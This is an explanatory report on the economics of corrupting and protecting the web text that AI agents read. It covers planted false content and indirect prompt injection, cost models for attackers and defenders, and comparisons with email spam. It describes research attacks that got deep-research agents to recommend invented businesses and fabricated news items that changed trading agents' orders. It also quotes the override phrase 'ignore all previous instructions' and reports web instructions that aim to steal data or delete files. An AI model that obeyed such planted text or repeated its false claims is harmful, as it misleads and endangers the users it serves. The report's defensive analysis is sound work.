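# The costs of corrupting and protecting what AI agents read

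## How agents get their information and how the costs compare

An AI agent is a language model that uses software tools to search, read and act on a user's behalf. People ask agents to recommend restaurants, compare antivirus programs or cancel subscriptions. The agents work from web pages, forum comments, search results and data feeds that strangers wrote. A stranger who changes this material can change what the agent reports or does.

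Generative AI has made such text nearly free to produce, but checking it still costs something each time an agent reads it. How much this imbalance matters depends on what attackers spend and earn, and on what defenders spend to stop them. Attackers are whoever profits from corrupting what agents read, and defenders are users, agent makers, search engines and the platforms that host the text. Email spam, click fraud and payment fraud posed a similar problem earlier and offer a longer record of which rules and institutions shift the costs back onto attackers.

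### From question to answer

Most agents handle a request in much the same way. The model reads the user's question, decides whether it needs outside information and, if so, writes search queries. A search service runs them and returns a list of results, which the software places in the model's context window, the text the model works from when it writes. The model then answers, acts or searches again. Anthropic's *Web search tool*, part of the developer documentation for its Claude models, describes this loop and estimates one to three searches for a question about a single fact and ten or more for a comparison. If the search results contain too little information, a second tool fetches the whole page. Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* gives the length of an average web page as about 2,500 tokens, the word fragments by which AI companies bill. Newer versions of both tools let the model write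 a small program that discards irrelevant material before it enters the context window. This saves money but is a poor defence against planted comments, because they are usually relevant to the question.

Deep-research agents run many searches for one question and write a report with sources. Google's *Gemini Deep Research Agent* can search the web and read pages by default, and developers can add more sources of text by connecting it to outside tool servers. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, put 176 questions to three open deep-research systems. On average, STORM retrieved 28.4 different pages per question, Co-STORM 12.5 and OmniThink 5.9.

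Outsiders can write nearly everything an agent reads after the user's question and the developer's instructions, which they normally cannot change. Anyone can put up a website, and many pages let people other than their owners add content. Such user-generated content, which includes Reddit threads, Wikipedia articles and YouTube videos, made up 17 to 23% of the pages that the three systems retrieved, and Reddit alone supplied more than half of it. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents*, a test of six leading models, also identifies public reviews and calendar invitations as places where outsiders can add text. Site operators can also put text where ordinary visitors do not see it, such as in comments in a page's code and in the technical headers a server sends with the page.

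Once an agent has its information, it either answers the user or acts. The user at least sees a wrong answer, perhaps with a citation, but may not see an action. Anthropic warns developers that an agent that fetches untrusted pages while handling sensitive data might leak that data. Its fetch tool therefore opens only addresses that have already appeared in the conversation, such as in the user's message or earlier search results. This restriction makes private data harder to leak but does little to keep untrusted content from reaching the agent.

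### False content and hidden instructions

Corrupted text can mislead an agent about the world or contain instructions meant to direct it. False content is untrue or covertly promotional claims placed where agents will read them as evidence. In one of Zhang and colleagues' trials, Co-STORM answered a question about Mexican restaurants near Austin with a list of real ones. The researchers then added a 12-word recommendation for an invented restaurant, Sol Azteca, to the text of a Reddit search result before it reached the agent, without changing anything on the live web. In its new report, Co-STORM called Sol Azteca "highly recommended" and cited the Reddit thread.

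Hidden instructions, technically called indirect prompt injection, are text that tries to make an agent obey whoever wrote it instead of the user. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain that many applications are vulnerable because they combine the developer's instructions and third-party text into a single stream of ordinary language, with no reliable way to mark where one ends and the other begins. They searched 1.2 billion web addresses and confirmed 12,075 such instructions on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages in a million. On one site they found more than a thousand copies of an order to ignore all previous instructions and send the user to a different website. Site operators had placed about 81% of the instructions, sometimes to keep AI systems away from their content. People commenting on forums, blogs or social media had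 placed under 2%.

In 5,200 trials across 13 models, compliance was highest, at 8%, for smaller models that received the page as plain text, and fell to between 0.2 and 1.1% when the page kept its structure. Co-STORM repeated the false recommendation in about half of the runs in which it received one. The two studies used different models and tasks, so the gap is only suggestive, but an obvious explanation is that an agent already gathering restaurant recommendations can repeat a false one without departing from its task.

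A defender can sometimes detect a hidden instruction by its form, because few honest restaurant reviews address a machine. To catch Sol Azteca, someone has to check facts about Austin. Some texts combine both methods. One template in Khodayari and colleagues' collection contains an instruction to disregard all previous instructions, followed by a claim that its own page is the authoritative source on the topic.

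*AI Agent Traps* (Franklin, Tomašev and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) divides the attacks into six kinds by target. Content injection traps hide commands in page code or media files. Semantic manipulation traps skew the agent's reasoning with slanted or authoritative wording. Cognitive state traps corrupt its memory or the knowledge bases it consults, and behavioural control traps make it take unauthorised actions, such as sending out private data. Systemic traps set off failures across many agents at once, and human-in-the-loop traps use the agent's output to mislead the person supervising it. These last two kinds remain largely theoretical. According to the paper, the law does not yet settle who is liable when a trapped agent does damage.

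### The cost model

The same simple arithmetic covers both false content and hidden instructions. An attacker pays a fixed cost *F* to write and place the text. Agents then run *R* times on the topic. In each run the corrupted text reaches the agent with probability *e*, an event called exposure, and once exposed the agent does or says what the attacker wanted with probability *s*. Each success is worth *v* to the attacker. The attack pays when

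*R* × *e* × *s* × *v* > *F*

The number of successes is *R* × *e* × *s*, so each success costs *F* / (*R* × *e* × *s*). The attack is profitable whenever *v* is greater than this cost.

A defender who checks alone pays *n* × *c* per run, where *n* is the number of items the agent reads and *c* the cost of checking one, and loses *L* each time an attack succeeds. If checking catches a share *d* of the attacks, it is worth buying when

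*n* × *c* < *d* × *e* × *s* × *L*

The following values are illustrative.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| *F* | Attacker's fixed cost | $50 |
| *R* | Agent runs on the topic | 10,000 |
| *e* × *s* | Chance that a run is exposed and the attack succeeds | 0.3 |
| *v* | Attacker's gain per success | $0.10 |
| *L* | Victim's loss per success | $1 |
| *n* | Items read per run | 40 |
| *c* | Cost of checking one item | $0.005 |
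| *d* | Share of attacks that checking catches | 0.5 |

The attack succeeds in 3,000 of the 10,000 runs and costs the attacker $50, or under two cents per success. The attacker takes in $300, and other people lose $3,000. Without checks, each user expects to lose 30 cents per run. Checking 40 pages costs 20 cents and catches only half the attacks, which saves 15 cents, so users don't check. If they all checked separately, they would spend $2,000 to save $1,500.

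Checking the same 40 pages once and sharing the result with all 10,000 runs costs 20 cents in total. It saves the same $1,500 on average, but the savings vary more because a single check either catches the bad page for every run or misses it for every run.

Some of these values have support. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the page they had chosen to alter came back to Co-STORM in 60.6% of runs, and the invented name appeared in 50.6% of the reports from those runs, or 30.7% of all runs. That figure may overstate the attacker's success, because it assumes that the search engine's snippet of the page includes the planted sentence. The tests also used GPT-4o-mini, a small model well behind those of late 2026. Forty items is plausible, because Google's deep-research agent cited about 29 sources per report on the same questions, and agents can read pages they never cite. The attacker's $50 is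 an assumption until costs are measured, and the number of runs and the two dollar amounts per success are also assumptions.

The assumed checking cost of half a cent is realistic if a cheap model reads the page once. Google Cloud charges $0.75 per million input tokens and $3.75 per million output tokens for Gemini 3.8 Flash, and both prices will double in January 2027. Reading a 2,500-token page and writing a 200-token verdict therefore costs about 0.26 cents now and will cost about 0.53 cents then. At the current price, the user in the example would buy the check, since checking 40 pages would cost about 10 cents and save 15. But reading a page once cannot establish whether a restaurant exists. That takes at least one more search, for which Anthropic charges one cent, twice the assumed cost of the whole check.

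So the decision not to check is a close one and should not carry much weight by itself. It would also reverse if the loss per successful attack rose above $1.33, or if checking caught more than two thirds of attacks. The gap between 20 cents and $2,000 is much more robust because it depends only on how many runs share the pages.

These results arise partly because the attacker pays once, while defenders who check separately pay on every run. If the topic becomes ten times more popular, separate checking costs $20,000 instead of $2,000, and the attacker still pays $50. But this attack loses money below about 1,700 runs, so obscure topics are safer, at least until *F* falls.

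The attacker also gains much less than the victims lose. An abuse's externality ratio is the losses it imposes on others divided by what the abuser gains, and here it is 10. Any measure that cost this attacker a little over $250 would wipe out the profit and prevent $3,000 of harm. Even if every user bought separate checking, the attacker's takings would fall only to $150, still three times the outlay. To make the attack unprofitable, checks would have to catch more than five attacks in six.

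### What the example assumes

The 20-cent figure holds only if every run reads the same pages, the pages don't change after someone checks them, and every visitor gets the same text.

Runs on the same topic overlap, but only partly. Zhang and colleagues grouped their questions into 11 topics and counted the user-generated pages that came up for at least two questions on the same topic. Each of the three systems had such pages in at least 10 of the 11 topics, and OmniThink retrieved one product-comparison video for 11 different questions. Questions about weight-loss supplements produced almost no recurring pages. Overlap between products was weaker. STORM and Co-STORM used the same search service, but of the 181 recurring pages that either retrieved, only 37 were common to both. Sharing checks can still save money when overlap is modest. In the example, the agents make 400,000 page readings,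 and a shared check at half a cent per page costs less than the $1,500 it saves as long as those readings cover fewer than 300,000 different pages. Because agents return to the same threads, a single planted comment can be profitable, and a single check can be useful to thousands of readers. However, the defender has to check every recurring page, because the attacker needs only one and the defender does not know which.

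An attacker can wait until a page passes a check and then edit it, so pages need to be rechecked. Rechecking 40 pages every hour for a month would cost $144, much more than the 20 cents for checking them once but a small fraction of $2,000. Rechecking only after a page changes would cost less, but ordinary pages change constantly. Chen, Chen and Karray (2026), in *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, found that a simple comparison of two visits flags 7.2% of sites by chance, because of ordinary variation such as rotating headlines and advertisements.

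The researchers mainly studied the remaining assumption, that the checker and the agent receive the same page. An attacker could break it by cloaking, which means showing different text to different visitors, and give the checker a clean page and the agent a corrupted one. In October 2026 the researchers requested pages from 4,705 popular sites, once under the name of an ordinary browser and once under the names of various AI agents, keeping everything else the same. A visitor calling itself ChatGPT's page reader received the same page on 74% of sites, a refusal on 21% and an altered page on 5%. Most of the alterations had little to do with AI, since an unknown bot also received them on 2.9% of sites. Four sites served text that only AI visitors received. Three of them offered documentation, and the fourth, a major news publisher, served a bank's sponsored copy that neither human readers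 nor Google's search crawler received.

The assumption of identical text therefore holds well enough at present, and refusals are the bigger obstacle to shared checking. When Chen and colleagues sent Anthropic's fetcher to pages that had refused their imitation of it, 77% let it in, because it came from an address that Anthropic publishes. An outside checker has no such address. If it declares itself as an AI agent, about a fifth of popular sites turn it away, and if it poses as a browser, it gets the browser's copy of the page, which may differ from the agent's. An agent maker avoids the problem because it already has the text its agents received. Cloaking is rare today but could become more common if checks were shared. Franklin and colleagues describe servers that recognise an agent by the traces its software leaves and send it a different page. Few attackers have needed this trick so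 far, but a checker that protected thousands of readers at once would give them a reason to use it.

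## What it costs to write and place false content

The worked example assumed that the attacker paid $50, which has to cover writing the text, placing it where agents will find it and keeping it there. Generative AI has reduced the cost of writing much more than the cost of placement, because platforms still decide who may post and search engines still determine which pages an agent receives.

### Writing

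At Google Cloud's current price for Gemini 3.8 Flash, generating a 1,000-word article costs about half a cent. A person on California's minimum wage of $16.90 an hour earns that in roughly one second. A one-sentence forum comment costs less than a hundredth of a cent, and having the model read a 1,000-word thread first adds a tenth of a cent. Even after January's price rise, these amounts will be too small to matter to an attacker. Some attackers avoid these fees altogether. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* that capable models anyone can download now run on consumer computers, where no provider enforces usage rules or keeps records.

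Ten minutes of human editing at the minimum wage would cost $2.80, more than 500 times the price of generating the article with the model. But an attacker probably doesn't need an editor. In the Cornell Tech attack tests by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini wrote the planted sentences, and the agents often repeated them.

In *The Generative AI Paradox*, Ferrara (2026) argues that institutions used to learn something from certain kinds of proof because such proof was hard to fabricate. Similarly, a long, detailed product review once showed at least that somebody had spent an hour on it, which readers can no longer assume. But an account with years of history, or a page that search engines already favour, is still hard to produce on demand.

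### Reaching the agent

An attacker cannot foresee how users will phrase a question or which searches an agent will then run. Some pages come back whatever the phrasing, though, and Zhang and colleagues measured how often. For an agent *A*, a page *u* and a set *Q* of questions on one topic, they define the page's recurrence as

ρ = (number of questions in *Q* for which *A* retrieves *u*) / (number of questions in *Q*)

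The video that OmniThink retrieved for all 11 product-comparison questions has a recurrence of 1. Recurrence measures only how often agents retrieve a page. An agent can retrieve a page but cut the relevant passage, or read the passage and ignore it.

The researchers sampled the 176 questions from a catalogue of 4,334 on subjects where people tend to consult forums and manipulation could be profitable, such as cancelling an internet subscription, choosing antivirus software and buying cryptocurrency. The results therefore do not describe web searches in general. Commercial agents differ widely in how often they cite user-generated pages. These made up 12.1% of the citations in Gemini Deep Research's reports but only 0.4% in OpenAI Deep Research's, or three citations in 176 reports. OpenAI's agent may read such pages without citing them, but posting a forum comment to influence it looks much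 less worthwhile than doing so for Gemini's.

As in the Sol Azteca trial, the researchers simulated the attack by editing search snippets and posted nothing on the live web. For each system and topic, they picked the user-generated page the system had retrieved most often and added about 13 words promoting an invented product or business.

| | Co-STORM | STORM | OmniThink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in which the agent received the altered text | 60.6% | 76.2% | 57.4% |
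| Share of those runs in which the report named the invention | 50.6% | 48.6% | 37.8% |
| Share of all runs in which the report named the invention | 30.7% | 37.1% | 21.7% |

The paper's abstract gives 38–51% as the share of all reports that cite the attacker's text, but its introduction gives it as the share that mention the invented name, counting only runs in which the search engine returned the altered snippet. The detailed results match the introduction. No agent named an invention without having received the altered text, so the overall rate is the share of runs in which the agent received that text multiplied by the share of those runs in which it named the invention. For STORM that is 0.762 × 0.486, or 37%. The attacker therefore succeeds in 22 to 37% of all runs.

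Success also depended on the topic. When the systems received the altered text, they named an invented roadside-assistance company in 45 to 100% of reports and an invented cryptocurrency in 0 to 30%. The researchers suspect that language models are more cautious about unknown cryptocurrencies. The attack failed on weight-loss supplements because no system received the altered text in any run.

When the researchers altered three pages per topic instead of one, the overall success rate rose to 40.9% for Co-STORM, 45.8% for STORM and 32.8% for OmniThink, a relative increase of between a quarter and a half. If every placement costs the same, each success then costs two to two and a half times as much.

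The snippet test also makes the attack look stronger, because the 13 words were added to a snippet of only 25 and made up about a third of the result. In a harder version, the agents received whole Reddit threads of about 1,000 words with a 130-word promotional passage at the end. The passage was at most 4% of everything the agent retrieved. Diluting the planted text this way weakened the attack, but with three pages altered, the invented names still appeared in 18 to 31% of all reports.

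After a draft of the study became public, a Reddit community devoted to medical supplements recognised that it was a target of such attacks and changed its moderation. Zhang and colleagues then ran Co-STORM on 460 supplement questions adapted from Reddit posts, most about substances with little evidence behind them. Co-STORM received the planted text in 99 runs, or 21.5%, and named a non-existent compound in 46 reports, or 10%. When it received the text, it named the compound 46.5% of the time, close to its rate on the earlier topics, so nearly all of the drop from 31% to 10% came from receiving the text less often. The 21.5% figure may be high for supplement questions in general, because questions adapted from Reddit posts probably bring up more Reddit threads.

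An attacker on the live web would face costs that the emulation leaves out. In the emulation, the planted text always stayed up and always appeared in the snippet, and the researchers chose each page from the agents' own search records. Such records are cheap to get, since anyone can run the open systems, and 500 searches cost only $5 at Anthropic's price of one cent each. The cost of getting a comment past moderators and into a snippet is much harder to estimate, and the study measured neither step.

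### When planted content fails

In April 2026, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai published 27 real articles on nine public platforms and questioned ten Chinese and English-language AI search tools about them every day for a week (Liu, Hong and colleagues, 2026, *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*). Search Engine Journal reported on 19 October that four English-language tools had cited an invented concept within a week, while other planted topics mostly failed (Southern, 2026, *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds*).

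The articles covered three topics: an invented spacecraft fuel-tank procedure called the Cactus Gravity Protocol, an invented ergonomic keyboard, and whether AI will replace junior programmers within five years. Each article contained made-up figures or names so the researchers could trace any repetition to their own text. The last two columns below include only the answers each tool gave from the day it first cited an article on the topic.

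| Topic | Tools that cited it | Answers citing a planted article | Answers repeating a planted claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented concept | 8 of 10 | 63% | 32% |
| Invented keyboard | 3 of 10 | 36% | 5% |
| Junior programmers | 3 of 10 | 19% | 4% |

Over the whole week, the tools gave 1,004 answers, of which 75 repeated a planted claim. At least 66 of those 75 concerned the invented concept, so at most nine concerned the keyboard or the programmers, or roughly 1% of the answers on those topics. If the success rate in the worked example were 1% instead of 30%, the attacker would take in $10 instead of $300 and lose $40 on the attempt.

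However, only the two weaker topics in this first test mostly failed. Liu and colleagues then planted three posts about each of ten more made-up subjects, including a toy, a snack shop, a bookstore and a television show. Nine of the ten reached at least three tools, and 29% of all answers repeated a planted claim.

Competition from other sources is the most likely reason for the difference. The questions about the invented concept started with what it was, and since nobody else had written about it, a tool could only use the planted articles or report that it had found nothing. By contrast, many people have written about AI and programming jobs. The keyboard was also invented, but the questions about it led up to a decision on what to buy, where it had to compete with real keyboards. Liu and colleagues caution that the test cannot separate the effects of novelty, competition and question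 type, because all three varied together.

The ten extra topics fit this explanation fairly well. The worst performers were a smart-home device, a toy and a storage box, all consumer goods, although the storage box apparently failed because the tools misread its name. An invented photography project did best, with citations in 58% of answers. A test by Ahrefs, which sells search-optimisation software, also fits this explanation. Ahrefs invented a luxury paperweight brand and planted conflicting stories about it. According to PPC Land's *what ahrefs fake brand experiment actually proved about ai search*, almost all of the eight AI tools repeated fabrications from other sites even though the brand's own website denied them.

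The attacks that succeed most easily are therefore worth the least to an attacker. Hardly anyone will ask about the Cactus Gravity Protocol, so *R*, the number of agent runs on the topic, is close to zero. Questions that could earn an attacker money tend to have many honest sources already.

But the invented restaurant and dating app in the Cornell Tech tests had real competitors, and both made it into reports. The two studies used different systems, but the most important difference is probably where they put the text. Zhang and colleagues added a sentence to a page that the search engine already returned, whereas Liu and colleagues published new pages, which first had to displace established ones. A planted sentence seems to compete well once the agent reads it, but the attacker still needs a way to put it on a page that the agent will retrieve.

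Another Fudan experiment supports this reading. The researchers wrote matched pairs of articles about obscure travel destinations and put one of each pair on a platform that the tools often cited and the other on one that they seldom or never cited. In all five pairs, the article on the often-cited platform showed up first. Even the best of the less-cited platforms needed 20 articles before any tool cited one, and 40 articles on a self-hosted WordPress site produced no citations within a week. Assuming 1,000 words each, those 40 articles would cost about 20 cents to generate.

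Placing more articles on a favoured platform increases visibility, but with diminishing returns. One article on the Chinese portal Sohu produced 24 citations and 20 articles produced 128, so citations per article fell from 24 to about six. This comparison is a rough guide at best, because each quantity was tested with a different invented product. The tools also varied widely in how often they cited planted articles. DeepSeek cited none on any of the 13 topics in the first test and its follow-up.

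### Accounts and reputation

Liu and colleagues found that ordinary users can publish on an average of 8.2 of the ten sites each AI search tool cites most. They tried to open three accounts on each of 22 such platforms and to publish up to 20 harmless posts per account. On 15 platforms, the barriers to opening an account and to posting were both low or medium, and 18 platforms published posts within minutes or with no visible review. Reddit, the site that Google's AI search and Grok cited most, was harder. Registering takes only an email address, but new users need karma, which are points earned from other users' votes, and moderators are strict about deleting posts.

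People who don't want to build up accounts themselves can pay a vendor to post false content for them. Liu and colleagues paid a Chinese vendor $14 to promote an invented imaging technique. Within 28 minutes the vendor had put 13 posts on five platforms, at about $1.08 per post. An hour later Doubao, ByteDance's AI assistant, cited one of the posts and repeated its invented terms. Generating 13 articles would cost about seven cents, so nearly all of the customer's money goes to placement and the vendor's profit. The accounts had earlier posts about unrelated businesses, which suggests that the vendor spreads the cost of each account over many customers. The study establishes a price, but it covers only one purchase, one tool and a topic without competitors, so it doesn't show how often such attempts succeed.

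Some platforms make visibility depend on other users' approval, and an attacker then has to fake that too. Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, worked out what this costs for Community Notes, the system on X in which volunteers attach corrections to misleading posts. Several of the researchers work on Community Notes at xAI. Volunteers rate each proposed note, and a simple majority is not enough to publish it. The system predicts the rating that user *u* gives to note *n* as

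rating = μ + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ

Here μ is the average rating and *i*ᵤ is how generously the user rates notes in general. The terms *f*ᵤ and *f*ₙ place the user and the note on a single axis of opinion, which usually tracks political orientation. Their product accounts for the approval that comes from shared views. The note's own score, *i*ₙ, reflects the remaining approval, and X publishes the note if *i*ₙ exceeds 0.40. A few votes from both political camps can therefore raise a note's score more than a hundred votes from one camp.

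But a user's position on the axis depends only on that user's past ratings, so an attacker can build up accounts that appear to disagree and then have them all approve the same note. In simulations on X's published data, fewer than ten such votes were enough to publish 27 to 32% of the notes below the publication threshold. The share was 7 to 11% for notes scoring below the median and zero for notes the system already rated unhelpful, so faking agreement takes few votes mainly when a note is already close to publication.

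Selvam and colleagues price the attack as

*C* = *c*ₘ + *n*ᵥ × *n*ₐ × *c*ₐ + *n*ᵥ × *c*ᵥ

The first term, *c*ₘ, is the near-zero cost of training a model to predict how notes will score. The attacker needs *n*ᵥ votes and *n*ₐ accounts per vote. Each account costs *c*ₐ, about $3 a month for a prepaid phone plan, because X requires a verified number. Each vote costs *c*ᵥ, about $0.05 for ten seconds' work at the minimum wage. With ten votes and one account per vote, manipulating one note costs 10 × $3 + 10 × $0.05 = $30.50.

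That sum is too low even on the study's own evidence. In the simulation, every account first rated 100 other notes to establish its position. For ten accounts, that adds 1,000 ratings, or $50, for a total of $80.50, unless the attacker automates the rating. X also requires accounts to be at least six months old. If the attacker has to pay for the phone numbers for that whole time, the total rises to $230.50. The same accounts can then vote for a second note for only 50 cents in extra ratings, but each reuse makes it easier for X to notice that they keep voting together.

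The platform can raise the price much further. If only a random 1% of users could rate each note, the attacker would need 100 times as many accounts, and the $30.50 would become about $3,000. X has adopted a related safeguard. It recalculates each note's score using only ratings it solicited, and withholds the note if the two scores differ too much. So $30.50 is the price of beating the basic formula, and the price on X today is higher by an unknown amount.

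An ordinary forum comment needs no such consensus, and one account may be enough. So the assumed $50 is probably too high for a single comment on a lightly moderated site and too low for a platform that checks reputation carefully.

### Keeping the text up

Moderation raises the attacker's costs by making some placements fail. If a share *q* of posts survives long enough for agents to retrieve them, each surviving post costs the price of one placement divided by *q*. At the Chinese vendor's price of $1.08, removing nine posts in ten would raise the cost of each surviving post to about $11. The cost would rise further if moderators also closed the accounts, since the vendor would have to replace them and charge more. Liu and colleagues rated the risk of deletion as low on 13 of their 22 platforms, but they posted harmless material. Google's spam policies now also cover attempts to manipulate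 AI answers, according to Southern (2026), in *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard*.

AI tools can keep citing a post after it is deleted. Liu and colleagues took down all 27 of their articles after 11 days and kept questioning the tools for four more days. Citations fell, but Doubao kept citing the deleted articles about the invented concept until the experiment ended, and several other tools occasionally cited deleted articles. The researchers suspect the tools were relying on cached copies and outdated search indexes. An attacker who needs only a few days of visibility, for a short-lived scam or a product launch, may therefore pay nothing to keep the text up.

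## What attackers earn and how often they attack

In the worked example, the attacker earned ten cents each time an agent repeated the planted claim. Nobody has published the accounts of a business that plants text for AI agents. The best evidence on earnings comes from email spam, where researchers once counted a spammer's sales from inside the spam operation.

### What a million spam emails earned

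For *Spamalytics* (2008), Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues infiltrated Storm, a network of hijacked computers that sent spam. Storm's operators passed orders to these computers through relay machines. The researchers ran eight of the relays and changed the links in the outgoing emails, so that anyone who clicked reached a harmless copy of the spammers' online pharmacy. The copy showed an error at checkout, and the researchers counted each attempt to check out as a sale.

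Over 26 days, the relays passed on orders for 347.6 million pharmacy emails. Mail servers accepted about 82.7 million of them, the site received 10,522 visits, and 28 visitors tried to buy something. That is one sale for every 12.4 million emails. The 28 orders came to $2,731.88, so the revenue per million emails was

$2,731.88 / 347.6 = $7.86

Hiring someone to send spam cost just under $80 per million emails at the time. A customer paying that price would have spent more than $25,000 on this campaign, or nearly $1,000 for each sale of about $98. Online pharmacies typically paid spammers a commission of 40 to 50% of each sale. At 50%, the customer would have earned $3.93 per million emails, and sending would have had to be 20 times cheaper for the customer to break even. Twenty-eight sales is a small sample, but even 40 would have brought in only about $11 in sales per million emails, before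 commission was calculated.

Storm still kept sending pharmacy spam, so presumably somebody was making money. Kanich and colleagues suspect that Storm's owners ran the campaign themselves, because the pharmacy emails went to almost exactly the same mix of email providers as the emails that spread Storm's own malicious software, which only the owners had reason to send. In that case they paid nobody to send the spam, and their main cost was developing and maintaining the software, which the researchers guess took two or three good programmers. The researchers' relays handled about 1.5% of the network, so the whole campaign's sales were probably roughly $7,000 a day. A spammer could apparently make a living from a network like Storm only if they owned it rather than rented it.

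The researchers warn strongly against applying their sales rate to other campaigns. Still, this campaign's margin was narrow enough that a small added cost could have stopped it. For instance, postage of a thousandth of a cent per email, or $10 per million, would have exceeded the campaign's entire revenue.

### What spam cost everyone else

Rao and Reiley (2012), in *The Economics of Spam*, used infiltration studies of this kind to estimate that spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200 million a year worldwide. They put the losses of American firms and consumers at almost $20 billion a year, which gives an externality ratio (losses to others per dollar of revenue) of about 100. In the working-paper version, they calculate that this is three times the ratio for car theft and at least 100 times the ratio for car pollution.

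The losses include time wasted on junk, important messages misfiled as junk, filtering services, and mail servers with more than five times the capacity that email would otherwise need. The paper's abstract gives the $20 billion as the losses of Americans alone, but a passage from the paper that Hern (2012) quotes in *The economics of spam* gives it as a worldwide total. If the abstract is right, the ratio compares American losses with worldwide revenue and is therefore too low.

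In Digitopoly's *Is SPAM a public policy problem?*, the economist Joshua Gans examines the estimate. The largest part, $14 billion, assumes that people spend five seconds on each spam email that gets past their filters and value their time at $25 an hour. Gans thinks one second is more realistic, which would cut this part to $2.8 billion. Another $6.5 billion is spending on anti-spam technology, and he points out that the estimate ignores what security firms gain from it. He also puts the spammers' revenue at $300 million instead of $200 million. With that figure and one second per email, the ratio of cost to revenue drops to about 31.

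Other evidence would raise the ratio. Herley's *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* cites a detailed study that puts the revenue of all spammers at only tens of millions of dollars a year. If that revenue were $50 million, the original losses would give a ratio of 400. The ratio is therefore uncertain by a factor of ten or more, but all of these estimates are well above the 10 assumed in the worked example.

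Gans also questions whether the losses call for government action. On this view, $8 to 20 billion a year is the price of an email system that lets strangers write to anyone, and people who find that too expensive could move to closed networks. Agents could likewise read only approved sources, but they would lose the forum threads where people describe products they have used.

### Trading on what agents believe

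The most detailed estimate of what an attack on agents could earn comes from finance. In *Fake News, Real Crashes* (October 2026), Wang and Saxena tested a GPT-4o-mini agent that reads price data and news about a stock and decides whether to buy, sell or hold. They inserted fabricated text into the news it read about 15 American stocks and counted an attack as successful whenever the agent's order changed.

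Fabricated information changed the order in 62% of runs, while text that tried to override the agent's instructions changed it in only 14%. Two reports of about 30 words each worked every time on all 15 stocks. One announced the arrest of the company's chief executive, and the other the resignation of a finance chief who had admitted inflating revenue. The arrest report stopped working altogether when the researchers removed either its named source or urgent phrases such as "BREAKING".

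Generating such an item costs less than a cent. The researchers measured its effect in a backtest, which replays a trading strategy on past prices. Each agent had $10,000 of its own and could borrow another $10,000. A false item that favoured buying led an agent to place about $16,000 of orders.

To profit from those orders, the attacker has to buy the stock first and sell it once the agents have pushed up the price, a practice called front-running. Wang and Saxena estimate the possible profit at about $10 per agent. They calculated this from a rough assumption about how far an order moves the price of a thinly traded stock. The $16,000 came from the backtest, which ignored the agents' own effect on prices. The profit would be smaller on the stocks in the backtest, which were those of large and mid-sized companies.

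If *N* agents read the same feed and all act on the item, the forced orders total *N* × $16,000 and the estimated profit is *N* × $10, while the text still costs less than a cent.

| Agents acting on the item | Forced orders | Estimated front-running profit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $16,000 | $10 |
| 100 | $1.6 million | $1,000 |
| 10,000 | $160 million | $100,000 |

The estimate is unreliable in the last row. Orders that arrive together move a price more than the same orders spread over a day, so the profit per agent should rise at first. But few thinly traded stocks could absorb $160 million of orders within seconds, and a price jump that large would attract regulators.

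The attacker also needs trading capital, a broker and a way to get the item into the feed. The researchers inserted the item themselves, so exposure was certain, and they know of no published figure for how many automated readers a feed has. If these other costs came to $5,000, the attack would need 500 agents to break even.

The victims' losses are even less clear. In the backtest, a two-month campaign of false buy signals left the agents $1,309 better off on average than they would have been without it, mainly because one stock rose sharply. A campaign of false bad news cost them $309. If the front-runner's profit equals what the agents overpay, the externality ratio is close to 1, far below spam's. This ratio leaves out the extra risk that the agents' owners bear without knowing it.

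### Selling through chatbots

A seller can profit from a misled agent without any trading capital. Koebler (2026) reported in *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* that moderators of r/biohackers, a Reddit community for people who experiment with supplements and drugs, said companies selling hormone therapy and peptides had been posting there covertly so that AI chatbots would pick up their claims. Peptides are short protein fragments, often sold through a grey market. In late May 2026 the moderators announced a ban on new posts about either subject.

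Koebler's report gives no earnings, but the Storm campaign offers a rough comparison. Each visit to its pharmacy site produced 26 cents in sales, or 13 cents after a 50% commission. The worked example's ten cents per success is reasonable if most users who read the recommendation visit the seller. If only one in ten did, a success would be worth 1.3 cents, and the attacker's 3,000 successes would bring in $39, less than the $50 the attack cost. The attack breaks even when about one reader in eight visits the seller.

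Peptide sellers may well do better than Storm did. They keep the whole profit on each sale, while Storm got only a commission. They also reach people already interested enough to ask a chatbot about peptides, whereas Storm emailed everyone it could.

### How common hidden instructions are

In April 2026, Google reported on its search for hidden instructions in Common Crawl, a public web archive with monthly snapshots of 2 to 3 billion pages each. Google searched for typical phrases, used its Gemini model to judge the purpose of each match, and had people check the results. Most of the instructions were pranks, attempts to promote a business, or attempts to guide AI systems or keep them away. A small number were attempts to steal data or delete the user's files, but these were crude, and many looked like experiments.

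The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. At that pace it would triple in a year, but Google published no counts, so the increase may be from a very low base. The security company Forcepoint ran a similar search. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, neither company found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign. However, Forcepoint saw the same templates on several domains and suspects organised tooling.

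Khodayari and colleagues counted 15,387 hidden instructions on 11,722 pages, using data from Common Crawl and two internet-scanning services. Some instructions had more than one aim.

| Aim | Instructions |
|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, mostly by making it write nonsense | 8,894 |
| Protect personal data or copyrighted text | 4,093 |
| Expose visitors that are AI systems | 3,096 |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 |
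| Steal data | 13 |
| Unclear | 2,632 |

About one in ten tried to promote something, and fewer than one in a thousand tried to steal data.

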